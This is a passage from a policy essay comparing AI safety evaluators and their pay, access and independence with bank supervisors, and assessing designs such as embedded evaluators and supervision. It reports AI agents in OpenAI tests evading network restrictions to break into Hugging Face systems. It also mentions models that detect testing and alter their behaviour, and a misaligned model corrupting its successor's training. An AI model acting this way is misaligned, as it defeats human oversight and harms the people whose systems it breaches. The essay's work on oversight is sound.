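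AISI's access to models therefore depends on developers' goodwill, and in 2026 it became less reliable. In April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published findings six days after the model was announced. In September, Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 before release. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that nobody outside the United States had received that model. He also said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

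Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico broke the story, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). A senior American official described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. If so, AISI may still get the models, but later. Even a two-week delay could mean that AISI tests a model after the public has begun using it.

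### The American center

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. By the end of September 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its remit covers voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

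Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, according to the budget statement quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *fy26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* confirms that CAISI received $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts the figure at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund.

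Comparisons with Britain therefore vary. AISI's £66 million, about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used, is nearly nine times CAISI's appropriation but just under six times its funding including the loan. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, which would give CAISI around 30 people.

CAISI cannot block a model, and neither developers nor the federal government have to act on its findings. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and CAISI seems to have tested one of them days earlier. But Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between the president's advisers.

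Documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This may understate CAISI's work, since the companies choose what to publish. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, but NIST's website still features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June.

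CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. Its director, Collin Burns, lasted four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST then took over as acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that critics feared this would politicise CAISI's findings, while others hoped it would bring more influence and money.

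### The EU AI Office and METR

The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies with powers like those of a bank supervisor. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to know how readily the Commission will use these powers. The Office is funded from the Commission's budget and had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on policy or on promoting AI rather than on testing models.

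METR, a California nonprofit, is best known for measuring how long a task an AI model can complete on its own. It has a few dozen staff at most, relies mainly on donations, and has no legal powers. It tests some models before release by agreement with their developers. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have praised independent evaluators, but the Associated Press pointed out that the companies can stop using an evaluator or limit its access.

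METR does not sell its evaluations to developers, so it avoids the conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies face when bond issuers pay for their own ratings. But METR cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer grants access, whereas a rating agency can rate a bond from public documents if the issuer stops cooperating. Control over access could therefore give developers some of the influence over METR that fees gave bond issuers over rating agencies.

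### What evaluators earn

The AI Security Institute (AISI) adds a technical allowance to civil service salaries. The table uses AISI's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026 and sought researchers and engineers to attack AI models to find their weaknesses. AISI's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary, which excludes the allowance.

| AISI level | Base salary | Salary with allowance | With employer's pension contribution |
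|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £65,000–£75,000 | £76,500–£86,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £85,000–£95,000 | £98,700–£108,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £105,000–£115,000 | £122,900–£132,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £125,000–£135,000 | £146,600–£156,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £145,000 | £166,600 |

At the top level, the allowance nearly doubles the base salary. It lifts pay above the ordinary government scale, as the laws of 1989 and 2002 did for American financial regulators.

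A developer would have to advertise £290,000 in London for a job comparable to AISI's level 7 to match the roughly two-to-one pay gap in finance. The comparison of total pay is better documented. The New York Times reported that many AISI staff had turned down "multimillion-dollar pay packages" at AI companies. If that means at least $2 million a year, the offers were at least ten times AISI's top salary of about $195,000. If the $2 million was spread over four years, a common period for share awards, the ratio falls to about 2.6. Neither ratio compares cash salaries, because the newspaper doesn't separate salary from shares. The ratios also aren't typical of the industry, since they are based on offers to people whom developers especially wanted.

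Developers' equity makes the total pay gap larger than the gap in cash salaries. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in May 2026. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining AISI, to avoid a conflict of interest. A researcher choosing between AISI and a developer has to guess what the developer's shares will be worth, whereas the size of a banker's bonus is known once the bank pays it.

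AISI's top advertised salary has risen by only about 7% since its launch in late 2023. The adverts then went up to £135,000, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*. The government's reluctance to pay some officials far more than others probably limits salaries more than a lack of money does. Paying 100 people £145,000 each would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of AISI's annual budget, and doubling those salaries would cost another £14.5 million.

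Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that government struggles to recruit model testers because they could easily earn more in the private sector. If CAISI has 30 staff, raising each salary by $100,000 would cost $3 million, almost a third of its appropriation. CAISI also requires American citizenship, and none of its six teams was hiring at the end of September, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. Britain's AISI says it may be able to employ people of any nationality, which gives it a much larger pool of candidates, since researchers in the field come from all over the world.

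### Moves between evaluators and developers

Staff have moved in both directions between AI companies and evaluators, but most of the known cases involve senior people. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and AISI's advert mentions colleagues who came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards.

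Other researchers never worked for a developer. After studying at Harvard, Xander Davies joined AISI instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, and at 25 he was leading a team there that attacks models. Jade Leung gave up her full-time post as AISI's chief technology officer at the end of September 2026, but not to join a developer. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes the change to personal circumstances and says she will become the institute's vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

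Officials can also lose their jobs because they once worked for a developer. The White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. If other researchers conclude that they could lose a government job within a week because of a past employer, CAISI will find it harder to recruit the people who know most about frontier models. Higher salaries would do little to lower that political barrier.

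None of these bodies appears to publish a turnover rate, so outsiders can't tell whether they lose staff faster than financial regulators did. An AISI advert copied in Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* asks that applicants be able to stay at least 24 months. Both AISI staff and Kratsios speak of a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect people to leave. If everyone stayed exactly two years, an institute would replace half its staff each year. In Lucca and colleagues' study of bank regulators, half of all stays lasted more than six years.

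Short staff tenures may do less harm at AI safety institutes than at bank supervisors. An examiner's knowledge of a particular bank remains useful for years, while a test designed for one generation of models may be too easy for the next. A recruit who has just left a developer may know more about current models than a colleague who left one three years ago. But an institute with frequent departures would still lose contacts in government and experience in negotiating with developers.

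### Strain among AISI's staff

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several AISI employees had gone on sick leave because of stress. Kommersant's Russian summary, *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, attributes the stress to tight schedules for testing unreleased models and fear of what the technology could do. Morale had fallen, and a former employee said that believing you work on the world's most important problem can make a workplace stressful and sometimes toxic. Babel's Ukrainian summary, *FT*, adds that the employees on leave were receiving psychological help and that specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially worried.

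These accounts come from unnamed people and do not show how common the problem is. They also give little reason to blame low pay, since employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described similar strain while earning far more. Pressure from testing schedules is more specific to evaluators, because developers decide when to release a model and an institute must work to that timetable if it wants its findings to matter. Bank examiners can usually plan an inspection months ahead, though they too work under pressure when a bank is failing.

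A sense of mission helps AISI recruit people who could earn several times as much elsewhere. If the former employee is right, it can also make the work harder to bear. Bond and Glode's model of public service does not include this second effect.

### Measurement, computing power and the hiring cycle

Banks have recorded defaults for generations, so supervisors can eventually compare a predicted loss with the actual one. AI evaluators have much less evidence to work with, and they have no standard way to test AI agents, which carry out many steps without human prompting. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way.

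AISI is also studying whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. An evaluator who suspects this has no equivalent of the check available to Germany's central bank, which could compare different banks' risk estimates for the same borrower.

Having their own computing power makes evaluators only partly independent of developers. AISI has substantial computing resources, but the best closed models normally run on their developers' servers. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and AISI found that two recent ones performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute without access to a new closed model could therefore study similar abilities in open-weight models several months later, but it could not check the closed model's safeguards or warn anyone before its release.

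Governments may also come to rely on developers for computing. Britain's new biosecurity programme, which is separate from AISI, will get £165 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK. Its job is to counter biological threats rather than evaluate the two companies, but an evaluator that accepted help on this scale would have more reason to avoid offending the firms it tested.

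Bank supervisors have been able to recruit when banks were cutting jobs, as the New York Fed did in 2009. AI evaluators have not yet had that chance, because frontier developers have been expanding since Britain and the United States set up their institutes in 2023.

| Feature | Financial supervisors | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Thousands of banks, a few of them very large | About half a dozen frontier developers |
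| Power to compel or sanction | Usually broad, though some agencies did not use it | Broad at the EU AI Office since August 2026; none at AISI, CAISI or METR |
| Maturity of measurement | Long records of defaults and losses, but poor data on new products | Few standard tests, and models may behave differently when tested |
| Control of test access and computing power | The law gives access to records; most checks need little computing | Developers control closed models and usually the servers they run on; evaluators can run open-weight models themselves |
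| Staff motives | Mixed evidence on public service; many use the job to build a career in industry | Strong sense of mission among some staff, who accept large pay cuts; little systematic evidence |
| Slumps in which to recruit | Recurrent, as in 2009 | None since the institutes began in 2023 |

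## Which lessons from finance hold for AI evaluators?

A finding about bank supervisors should carry over to AI evaluators only if the condition that produced it also exists in AI. The table applies that test to five findings.

| Finding in finance | Condition behind it | Do AI evaluators meet it? | Does the finding carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most employable staff leave soonest | Industry pays more for the same skills | Yes, by a wider margin | Fully |
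| Hoping for an industry job makes some officials tougher and others more lenient | Toughness pays when many employers can see it; favours pay when the likely employer is the firm under review | Few employers, and many are under review | Partly, with more risk of favours |
| Regulators depend on firms' own models and data | Firms hold the information and gain from a favourable result | Yes, and developers can also refuse access | Fully |
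| Agencies find problems but do not act | Leaders are reluctant to use the agency's powers | Only the EU AI Office has such powers | Only to the EU AI Office |
| Raises please staff more than they improve oversight | Powers, headcount or will limit oversight more than pay does | Yes, though skill is scarcer too | Partly |

### Who leaves, and where they go

Staff with postgraduate degrees left American bank regulators about two years sooner than their colleagues, probably because other employers would pay more for their skills. That reason applies even more to AI evaluators than to bank examiners. A bank has to retrain an examiner who has never made a loan, but someone who breaks chatbots' safeguards for a government could do much the same work for a developer right away.

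Developers are no longer the only employers competing with AISI for staff. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator with continuing access inside a developer. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, more than four times AISI's annual budget, although some of it will presumably go on computing rather than salaries. British financial regulators faced similar competition from consultancies after 2013. A researcher who leaves AISI for Accenture still evaluates AI, but does so for a paying client.

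This verdict rests on the condition rather than on departure figures, since none of the institutes appears to publish its turnover. The harm from turnover also depends on the job. Short stays may do little damage among evaluators who test finished models, but an embedded evaluator needs to know which monitoring tools cover which systems and which managers take warnings seriously. This takes months to learn, and the knowledge is lost when the evaluator leaves.

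### Whether toughness pays

Tough enforcement seems to have helped SEC lawyers' careers because court records named them, and because the law firms that hired them were not the ones they had opposed. Evaluators at AISI or METR cannot build a reputation by winning cases, since neither body can fine or sue anyone. They can still build one by finding flaws that a developer's own staff missed. Developers employ people to find such flaws, so discovering a serious vulnerability makes an evaluator more attractive to them, even to the company whose model had it.

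It is less clear who would reward an evaluator for saying that a company should delay a release or that its managers ignored a warning. That kind of toughness costs the developer money and doesn't show a skill it wants to pay for.

The small number of employers makes this worse. If an evaluator would be equally happy to work at any of six developers, offending one closes off a sixth of her options, whereas a bank examiner in a region with 200 banks loses half a percent. The evaluator is also far more likely to be reviewing a future employer, as patent examiners and rating analysts were when they did favours. But a rival developer might think better of her for exposing a competitor, and nonprofits, universities and governments may prefer people with a record of independence. If evaluation grows into an industry, more employers will have reason to value that record.

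Publishing reports under evaluators' own names could help them demonstrate their skill to employers everywhere, as court records did for SEC lawyers. If their findings stay inside the developer, they can impress only that developer. Embedded evaluators face the greatest conflict of interest, because they may spend months in a likely employer's offices. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which suggests that the company sees the problem.

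A dispute at OpenAI may discourage openness among both its staff and outside evaluators. In October 2026 the company dismissed three employees, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will lose informal sources, and those who hope to work at OpenAI may become less candid themselves.

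Nobody appears to have compared AI evaluators' findings with where the evaluators later worked. The argument that they might favour prospective employers therefore rests on their resemblance to patent examiners, and the argument that they might work harder on their resemblance to Moody's analysts. An evaluator could easily do both, by searching hard for technical flaws and being lenient on questions about management.

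### Developers' own models and data

German banks underestimated default risk when a low figure saved them capital. A developer has the same incentive to understate risk whenever its own safety tests determine which safeguards it must add or whether it can release a model.

Developers also control what evaluators can tell the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public report, and readers cannot tell how much this process removed.

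*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes adapting banking's partial remedy for biased models. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank's own models cannot reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives €100 million and the bank's model gives €60 million, the bank must use €72.5 million. Mehta would have AI developers publish both their own risk score and one calculated from standard tables, so that outsiders could see the difference. However, AI has no accepted standard method to serve as the floor.

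One of Mehta's measures counts the hours that experts spend attacking a model and weights each hour by the testers' independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's internals has an access weight of 1, while an hour through the ordinary public interface has a weight of 0.2. If the testers are equally independent, 1,000 hours through the public interface count the same as 200 hours with full access. Mehta calls these weights illustrative, so there is no evidence for the five-to-one ratio. But a developer that reports only the number of testing hours still leaves out important information about the testers' access and independence.

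AI evaluators have one advantage over bank supervisors. With a copy of a model, they can run the same test thousands of times, whereas a bank examiner cannot rerun a year to see how often a borrower would default. Repeated testing can therefore make up for some of the historical data that evaluators lack, provided the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

### Findings that change nothing

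The Office of Thrift Supervision could have taken formal action against Washington Mutual years before the bank failed, but chose not to. AISI, CAISI and METR cannot fail in that way because they have no power to give developers orders. When a developer ignores one of their findings, the fault lies with the developer, or with the government that gave the evaluator no powers, so hiring braver evaluators would not fix the problem.

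The best-known AI incident of 2026 resembles the SEC's handling of Madoff more than the supervision of Washington Mutual, because people had the evidence and misread it. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Those engineers presumably had better access and higher pay than any public evaluator, so neither access nor pay guarantees that evaluators will understand the evidence they see.

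Evaluators who are given the power to stop a release might still not use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss regulator FINMA, which had concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The EU AI Office now has powers of its own and could repeat this pattern.

### What higher pay could buy

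Nobody measured whether supervision improved after financial regulators raised pay, and most of the failures before 2008 had main causes other than low pay. Higher pay at AISI would likewise not have given it access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release.

However, a lack of skill probably limits oversight more in AI than it did in banking, because AI evaluators still have to invent many of their tests. Where evaluators already have access, better-paid specialists might find more problems.

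A raise would mainly affect people with ordinary outside offers. A researcher who has turned down ten times her AISI salary is evidently not there for the money, and doubling her pay would still leave the offer five times as large. But a £55,000 raise would close the gap for a researcher who earns £145,000 at AISI and could earn £200,000 at a technology company. AISI may have more staff in that position than the newspaper stories suggest.

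### Closer to rating agencies or to bank examiners?

Accenture's position at Anthropic is the closest to a rating agency's. Anthropic pays for the work directly, though it says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. Accenture therefore has other income to lose if it offends Anthropic. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was in a similar position when it signed Enron's false accounts, since Enron paid it millions.

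On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. They wrote that frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that its pay should not depend on its findings. Accenture's joint business group seems to conflict with the condition about other business. A fixed fee would meet the pay condition, but the developer could still decline to renew the contract after a harsh report.

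METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but it needs their consent for access. Inside Anthropic it can see much of what a bank examiner would see, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can end the arrangement. Some critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. That concern is closer to cultural capture, in which social ties influence a regulator's judgment, than to the issuer-pays problem, in which rating agencies are paid by the companies whose debt they rate.

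AI evaluators have so far mostly escaped the pressure that capital rules put on rating agencies. A favourable AI evaluation brings a developer good publicity but few legal benefits. If governments start rewarding developers for passing, demand for lenient evaluators will grow.

### Continuous supervision

The most ambitious design copies bank supervision directly. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that supervision might be the best way to manage the risks while allowing innovation. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he describes supervisors as regulatory staff who can gather information and have wide discretion over how to act on it. He suggests they should be able to delay, change or reverse a model's release.

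Under continuous supervision, staff would follow a developer's work all year instead of testing each finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that a test just before release could come too late, because a developer may use a model internally long before the public sees it, and some of the most serious risks could arise then. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor.

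This design would give evaluators the legal access and power they lack. The number of staff required also seems feasible. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that rate, supervising six frontier developers would take 90 to 120 people, about as many as AISI employs.

The main weakness that it imports is capture, since supervisors with wide discretion work closely with a firm and mostly in private. Wills therefore lists safeguards from other industries, and the financial evidence supports some of them better than others:

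- **Overlapping agencies** have the best support, because federal examiners caught problems that state examiners had rated leniently. But both agencies need their own right of access, which the FDIC lacked at Washington Mutual.
- **Horizontal examinations**, which look at the same question across several firms, would let supervisors make comparisons like the one that exposed German banks' biased estimates.
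- **Rotation** at least every five years is harder with so few developers. Each move would send a supervisor who knows one company's secrets to a direct rival.
- **A cooling-off period of several years** would cost an AI supervisor much more than it costs a bank examiner. If a developer would pay $500,000 a year more than her next-best job, a three-year ban costs her $1.5 million, and her knowledge of current models may be out of date by the end.

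Wills also suggests moving work off-site, reviews by other organisations, hiring people with varied outlooks, and appointing a devil's advocate. These measures are cheap, but there is little evidence from finance on whether they work.

Supervisors could also serve a government's interests instead of the public's. Mehta warns that officials could use safety reporting to spy on developers' capabilities, demand hidden access to models or punish companies that fall out of political favour. The White House's treatment of Anthropic and of CAISI's short-lived director makes this a practical concern. Mehta would limit by law what officials can do with the information and require legislators' approval to renew the scheme periodically. These safeguards work only if courts and legislators are willing to enforce them.

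### An industry-funded regulator

An oversight body funded by AI developers could offer market wages. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and must join. FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, examines them and can expel people from the industry. The SEC oversees FINRA, whose budget of $1.3 billion is almost as large as the SEC's own.

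In the AI version, Congress would require large developers to join the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, and a new federal agency would approve its rules. Minor changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, though the agency could still suspend them. Thomas thinks this would let the rules keep up with the technology. It would also stop companies from cutting safety work to get ahead, because every member would face the same requirements.

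Closing the pay gap is affordable at this scale. If the body employed 150 people at an average of $1 million, it would cost $150 million a year, or $12.5 million for each of a dozen members, which is little to companies that spend billions on computing. Compulsory membership would also prevent developers from threatening to take their fees to a more lenient regulator, as Washington Mutual could.

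But the body could not safely match developers' offers in full, because much of what developers offer is equity, and an evaluator who owned shares in a developer would lose money by reporting a danger. The body would have to pay in cash, and a developer that badly wanted one of its evaluators could still outbid it.

Capture by developers is the larger drawback. Each member company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and employees on loan from developers would help write the audit rules. People seconded to financial regulators had the same conflict of interest. Because there would be only a dozen members, each would have far more influence over the organization than one broker has over FINRA. Thomas acknowledges this risk but argues that developers already influence policy through private lobbying, whereas this process would be public.

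The design also shifts the pay gap to the new federal agency, which would have to judge whether the industry's rules were adequate, presumably with staff on government salaries. If those officials could not follow the technical arguments, they would end up approving whatever the better-paid body sent them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. By the end of November, both companies had made agreements, but the terms were quite different.

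Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the stronger of the two. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and access broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. They can publish without approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data. This fixes the problem with METR's earlier report, in which companies decided what private information the public could see.

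OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. This account of their terms draws on the companies' announcements, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; another test of its monitoring planned | Sets its own priorities within agreed access |
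| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could secretly work against OpenAI | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessors can see unreleased models and training data that outsiders rarely see, but OpenAI can approve many of their team members and choose which employees they talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee outside Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that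 none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. This disclosure is a useful protection, since the public can rarely see what is missing from bank supervisors' confidential reports.

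Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes they fall short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A possible takeover creates the same temptation as a possible job, but for the whole firm.

OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But without a firm deadline, a long delay in publishing a finding about management would give the company the kind of latitude that Washington Mutual had.

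Embedded evaluators can see more than what a developer chooses to send them, which solves part of the information problem. Like bank examiners, they have daily contact with the firm, but they lack an examiner's legal position. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervisors have pay that the firm cannot stop, a known series of escalating steps, and the power to act at the end of it, and that Anthropic's plan lacks all three. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence decisions.

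The teams are also small. A security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks are more than twice as large. OpenAI's shorter pilots will end before a new bank examiner would normally become useful.

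Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent body. If six developers contributed equally, one that withdrew in anger would remove a sixth of the budget instead of all of it. The proposal would also give evaluators a contractual right to stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have some stake in the idea. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere, and that lasting oversight needs a law.

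Supervision by agreement has a precedent. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that before the Federal Reserve existed, New York banks submitted to inspections by their own clearing house, which could suspend or expel a weak member. Expulsion hurt because a bank needed the clearing house to settle its payments, whereas an AI developer that dismisses its evaluators loses some credibility but keeps its customers.

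### Outside audits

An audit is narrower than supervision, because an outside firm checks a company against set requirements at intervals. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 encourages developers to engage an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord may therefore make it slightly more embarrassing to stop the assessments. But it creates no legal right of access and no sanctions, and if developers choose and pay their auditors, it reproduces the issuer-pays conflict of interest in credit rating, where issuers pay the agencies that rate them.

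State measures could give audits more force. Illinois's SB 315 relies on outside audits, and a legal duty to have one would stop developers from declining, though it would not by itself stop them from picking the auditor who asks the fewest questions. California's AB 1405 concerns a public registry of AI auditors, which could help officials see who audits whom and exclude firms with a poor record. But registration does little about auditors' fees or access. American regulators formally recognised the main rating agencies before 2008, and those agencies still gave high ratings to securities that collapsed.

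Another California bill, SB 813, comes closest to putting private evaluators in the rating agencies' position. The bill was pending when Thomas described it in April 2026. A state commission would license private organisations to verify developers. Verification could give a developer some protection from liability, so developers could benefit from a favourable verdict much as banks benefited from a high rating. If developers could also choose among competing verifiers, the most lenient would have an advantage unless the commission withdrew licences from bad verifiers.

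Enforcement by others may give evaluators' findings more weight than any of these audits. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. An evaluator's report could become evidence in such a case, giving evaluators something closer to the SEC lawyer's public record. But developers would then have a reason to grant evaluators less access, as long as access remains voluntary.

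### Where the comparison with banking breaks down

Finance has better measurements than AI evaluation, which is a serious objection to copying its rules. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor can notice when money is missing. Mehta points out that a model's capabilities have no equivalent accounting check, and that no market continually reprices a developer's risk the way investors reprice a bank's. Ratios and thresholds borrowed from banking could therefore give false assurance.

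The objection about poor measurement is weaker against the lessons about staff and incentives. State and federal bank examiners disagreed most where ratings depended on judgement. When measurement is poor, AI evaluators must rely on judgement even more than bank examiners do, and an overly generous assessment is harder to detect.

Speed is a problem for almost every design. Suppose a developer produces a new model every three months and one team needs four months to review each. After a year the team has reviewed three of the four models, and it falls one further behind every year. Rosenbacke and colleagues call unresolved questions of this kind "review debt". They want developers to publish how long each model took to build and to check, and to commit in advance to what must be finished before the next step. More staff would help only if several teams can work at the same time.

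Banking's methods for containing a failure may not work for AI either. Authorities can protect depositors, and a central bank can lend to banks in a panic. If a dangerous model spread beyond its developer's control, nobody would have a comparable way to limit the damage. Preparing for failure, as Schwarcz advises, would therefore help less in AI than in banking, and prevention matters more.

Mission-driven recruits are a better reason for optimism. People who joined AISI because they fear AI have a motive to be strict that many bank examiners lacked. But the same motive can take them to a developer if they decide they could make models safer from the inside. Wanting to make AI safe doesn't tie people to government work the way a sense of public service does. Evaluators can also come to share the outlook of developers' safety staff, since the two groups often have similar worries and may know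 each other well.

Automation could eventually make the pay gap less important. If AI systems did most of the testing, an institute would need fewer people and more computing power. Three outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face incident had only six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. But they acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

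As these tools improve, people who can spot their errors will become more valuable, and developers will want to hire them too. The best tools may also come from the companies under review. An evaluator that used a developer's model to check that developer's work would be in much the same position as the German supervisors who relied on banks' own risk estimates. Using a rival's model would provide a second opinion, as long as the two models did not miss the same problems.
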